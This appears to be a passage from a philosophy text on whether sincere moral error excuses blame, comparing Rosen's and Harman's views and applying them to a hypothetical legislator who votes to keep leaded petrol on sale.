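If Gibbard and Darwall are right, the people who feel condemned by moral disagreement are partly right, because someone who judges that an act is wrong has to believe that those who do it are to blame unless they have an excuse. She can still keep quiet, she may lack the standing to complain, and she may think well of them in other ways. But if she says that their act is wrong and that they don't deserve blame, she should be able to say what excuses them.

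The minister can easily find an excuse for a driver who never heard that lead is harmful. It is much harder to find one for an opponent who knows about the harm and sincerely believes drivers have a right to cause it. Most people in moral disputes think they are right, so whether sincerity excuses them affects how many people she would have to blame.

### Whether sincere moral error excuses

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, argues that it often does. His argument, in outline, is this.

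1. If people do wrong because they don't know it is wrong, they are to blame for it only if they are to blame for not knowing.
2. They are to blame for not knowing only if they neglected something they ought to have done to find out.
3. Some people who do terrible wrongs have neglected nothing of the kind.
4. So some people who do terrible wrongs are not to blame for them.

Rosen supports his second premise with the example of Ed, who strays onto private land while walking in the woods. If Ed ignored the signs, he is to blame for trespassing. If he looked for signs but missed them, he isn't to blame. He could have checked the boundary at the municipal office before he set out, but morality requires only ordinary care.

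Rosen's main example for the third premise is a Sumerian lord who buys and sells slaves in the ancient Near East, where nobody had ever objected to slavery in principle. Only a moral genius would have seen that it was wrong. Another example is an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters', because everyone he respects does the same. He treats his daughters unfairly, and Rosen thinks he ought to apologize when he realizes this, but doesn't think he deserves blame. Rosen compares such people to the mathematicians who failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, who could have found the answer by reason alone but were not at fault for missing it.

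The philosopher Michael Zimmerman had reached a similar conclusion in 1997, and by 2004 Rosen was defending a stricter one. As Harman explains it, people who do wrong without knowing it are blameworthy only if the act results from their having earlier knowingly neglected a duty to examine their moral beliefs. Few people can remember such neglect, and others can hardly ever identify it, so on this view nobody can be confident in blaming an opponent who thinks he is right.

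In his notes, Rosen suggests that the excuse could also cover people who act from indifference. In his example, Bonnie elbows a parent with two whining children out of the way and takes their taxi. She later says that she knew it was wrong but didn't care. Rosen suggests that she was ignorant after all, because she didn't know how much other people's welfare matters. He thinks that she would not be to blame if a virus had changed her values in this way and she had thought carefully about them since. He calls the step from indifference to ignorance "highly tendentious" and admits that he has only asserted that ordinary selfish people resemble Bonnie. If they do, the excuse covers the people who seem to deserve blame most, and some readers will take this as a reason to reject one of his premises.

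Harman accepts the first premise but rejects the second. She thinks that people can be to blame for a false moral belief even if they did everything they should have to find out the truth. She agrees, however, that ignorance of facts can excuse. In one example, Anne gives her sick husband what she has every reason to think is medicine, and it poisons him. Rosen might explain Anne's innocence by saying that she didn't know she was doing wrong. Harman replies that it is enough to say that Anne didn't know she was poisoning him. Anne's case therefore gives us no reason to excuse someone who knows exactly what he is doing but falsely believes it isn't wrong.

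Harman's example of such a person is a member of a Mafia family who kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. He has thought about morality and concluded that a man's first duty is to his own people, and that everyone else has fallen for a sentimental idea about loving strangers. He believes he is doing the right thing, but Harman considers him clearly blameworthy.

Her explanation draws on Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). People deserve blame when they act from caring too little about what matters morally, such as other people's lives, whether or not they think of these things as moral. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, believes that he has a duty to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't do it because he responds to Jim as a human being. Arpaly and Harman both think that Huck deserves praise for this, even though he believes it is wrong.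 Harman adds that he deserves blame for the belief, since holding it is a way of caring too little about Jim.

She even argues that sincerity can make things worse. Kurt is a public intellectual who campaigns against same-sex marriage because he believes homosexuality is wrong. Louis thinks same-sex couples have a right to marry, but he works just as hard for the same campaign because it pays him well. Harman thinks a gay man who cannot legally marry can resent both of them for acting against his rights, and can also resent Kurt for thinking less of his relationship.

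The example shows that sincerity doesn't always reduce blame, but her conclusion that Kurt is more blameworthy is less convincing. Louis knows what he is taking from other people and sells it anyway, which insults them in a different way. Kurt might also stop if he were persuaded that he was wrong, whereas Louis would stop only if he were paid more. Kurt's mistake is to think too little of the people he harms. A legislator who overvalues drivers' liberty may not think little of children, though Harman would probably say that he cares too little about them.

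Some philosophers hold that a false moral belief excuses a person only if their evidence justified it. Harman replies that if clever arguments and trusted elders can justify a false moral belief, they could justify the Mafia killer's belief too. Her opponents can deny that anything could justify a belief like his. She answers that which moral questions are easy depends on where and when a person lives. Rosen makes the same observation but draws the opposite conclusion from it.

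Ordinary people may hold a view somewhere between theirs. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, a cruel dictator's son who grows up sharing his father's values and has people tortured on a whim. She expected most people to doubt that he was responsible for what he did. In a 2010 study, David Faraci and David Shoemaker found that people did consider him blameworthy, though less so than a man without such an upbringing. But JoJo is an extreme character, and people may judge a misguided legislator differently.

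The dispute also affects the minister's own decisions under moral uncertainty. If Harman is right, what she should do depends on her beliefs about facts, such as what lead does to children, and not on how much credence she gives each moral theory. On this view, an inquisitor who is sure he must burn heretics still shouldn't burn them, and his certainty doesn't excuse him. That verdict is more attractive than any that expected choiceworthiness can give. But Harman's view doesn't help the minister choose, because she has no access to the moral truth apart from her moral beliefs.

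### A vote for leaded petrol

Suppose a legislator votes to keep leaded petrol on sale for ten more years, and the lead harms thousands of children. His colleagues can call the vote wrong, in the fact-relative sense, without knowing anything about him, but to judge him they need to know how he came to vote that way.

| Why he voted for it | Given the facts | Given the evidence | Given his beliefs about the facts | Whether he is to blame |
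|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake about the facts | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
| Careless belief | Wrong | Wrong | Right | For his carelessness |
| Indifference | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| Sincere moral mistake | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Disputed |

He made an **honest mistake** if he relied on the best studies of the day, which missed the danger because of an error no legislator could have noticed. He is then in the same position as the doctor in case 5. We can't conclude from his vote that he is callous, or even that he is a poor judge of evidence. He has good reason to feel terrible, but his feeling should be closer to what Rosen, following Bernard Williams, calls agent regret, which is what a careful driver feels after hitting a pedestrian through no fault of his own. He also ought to help repeal the law. If he refuses once he knows about the error, he can no longer use it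 as an excuse.

The legislator was careless if he believed a refiner who told him over lunch that lead was harmless, and never opened the health ministry's report on his desk. He meant no harm, but he is to blame for not reading it, and how much depends on what his job requires. Rosen points out that when others have trusted an expert with a high-stakes decision, people may fault the expert for missing even something very hard to discover. A legislator isn't an expert on lead, but he has researchers, and voters trust him to use them. A driver who believed the same refiner would have a better excuse.

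One unread report doesn't make him a careless person, since legislators vote on hundreds of bills. His colleagues may think worse of him if he left it unread because he was afraid of what it contained. Philosophers call this motivated ignorance, and Harman allows that it can make someone blameworthy. They may also think worse of him if he suspected that lead was dangerous and voted anyway. Similarly, a woman who puts a powder in someone's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or poison, can't plead ignorance.

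He was **indifferent** if he read the report, believed it, and voted to keep the fuel because the refinery pays for his campaigns. Unless Rosen's argument about Bonnie works, he is to blame, and on Scanlon's account parents have good reason to stop trusting him with decisions about their children. Even so, his colleagues have learned only how he treats strangers' children when money is involved, not whether he is cruel to his own or would lie to a friend.

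He made a **sincere moral mistake** if he also believed the report but concluded, after much thought, that people's freedom to use what they have lawfully bought matters more. Parfit's three senses give the same results for him as for the indifferent legislator, because he too was right about the facts. Rosen would excuse him if he had thought about it as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect. Harman would not, but does excuse a false moral belief that comes from a blameless mistake about the facts. If he had put liberty first partly because good evidence led him to think the harm was slight, both would excuse him.

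His colleagues usually see only the vote, which is the same in every case. They learn more from what he does next. Suppose that, of 100 legislators who voted to keep the fuel, 60 were honestly mistaken about the facts, 30 were careless and 10 were indifferent. The laboratory then publishes a correction and parliament votes again. If 90% of the honestly mistaken, half of the careless and 10% of the indifferent change their votes, 30 legislators still support the fuel, of whom 6 were honestly mistaken, 15 careless and 9 indifferent. The indifferent have gone from 10% of the fuel's supporters to 30%, so a colleague who assumed that a supporter was indifferent would still be wrong seven times in ten.

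A legislator who sincerely puts liberty first would also vote the same way twice. To tell him apart from an indifferent colleague, the minister would have to see how he votes when protecting liberty would hurt the refinery.
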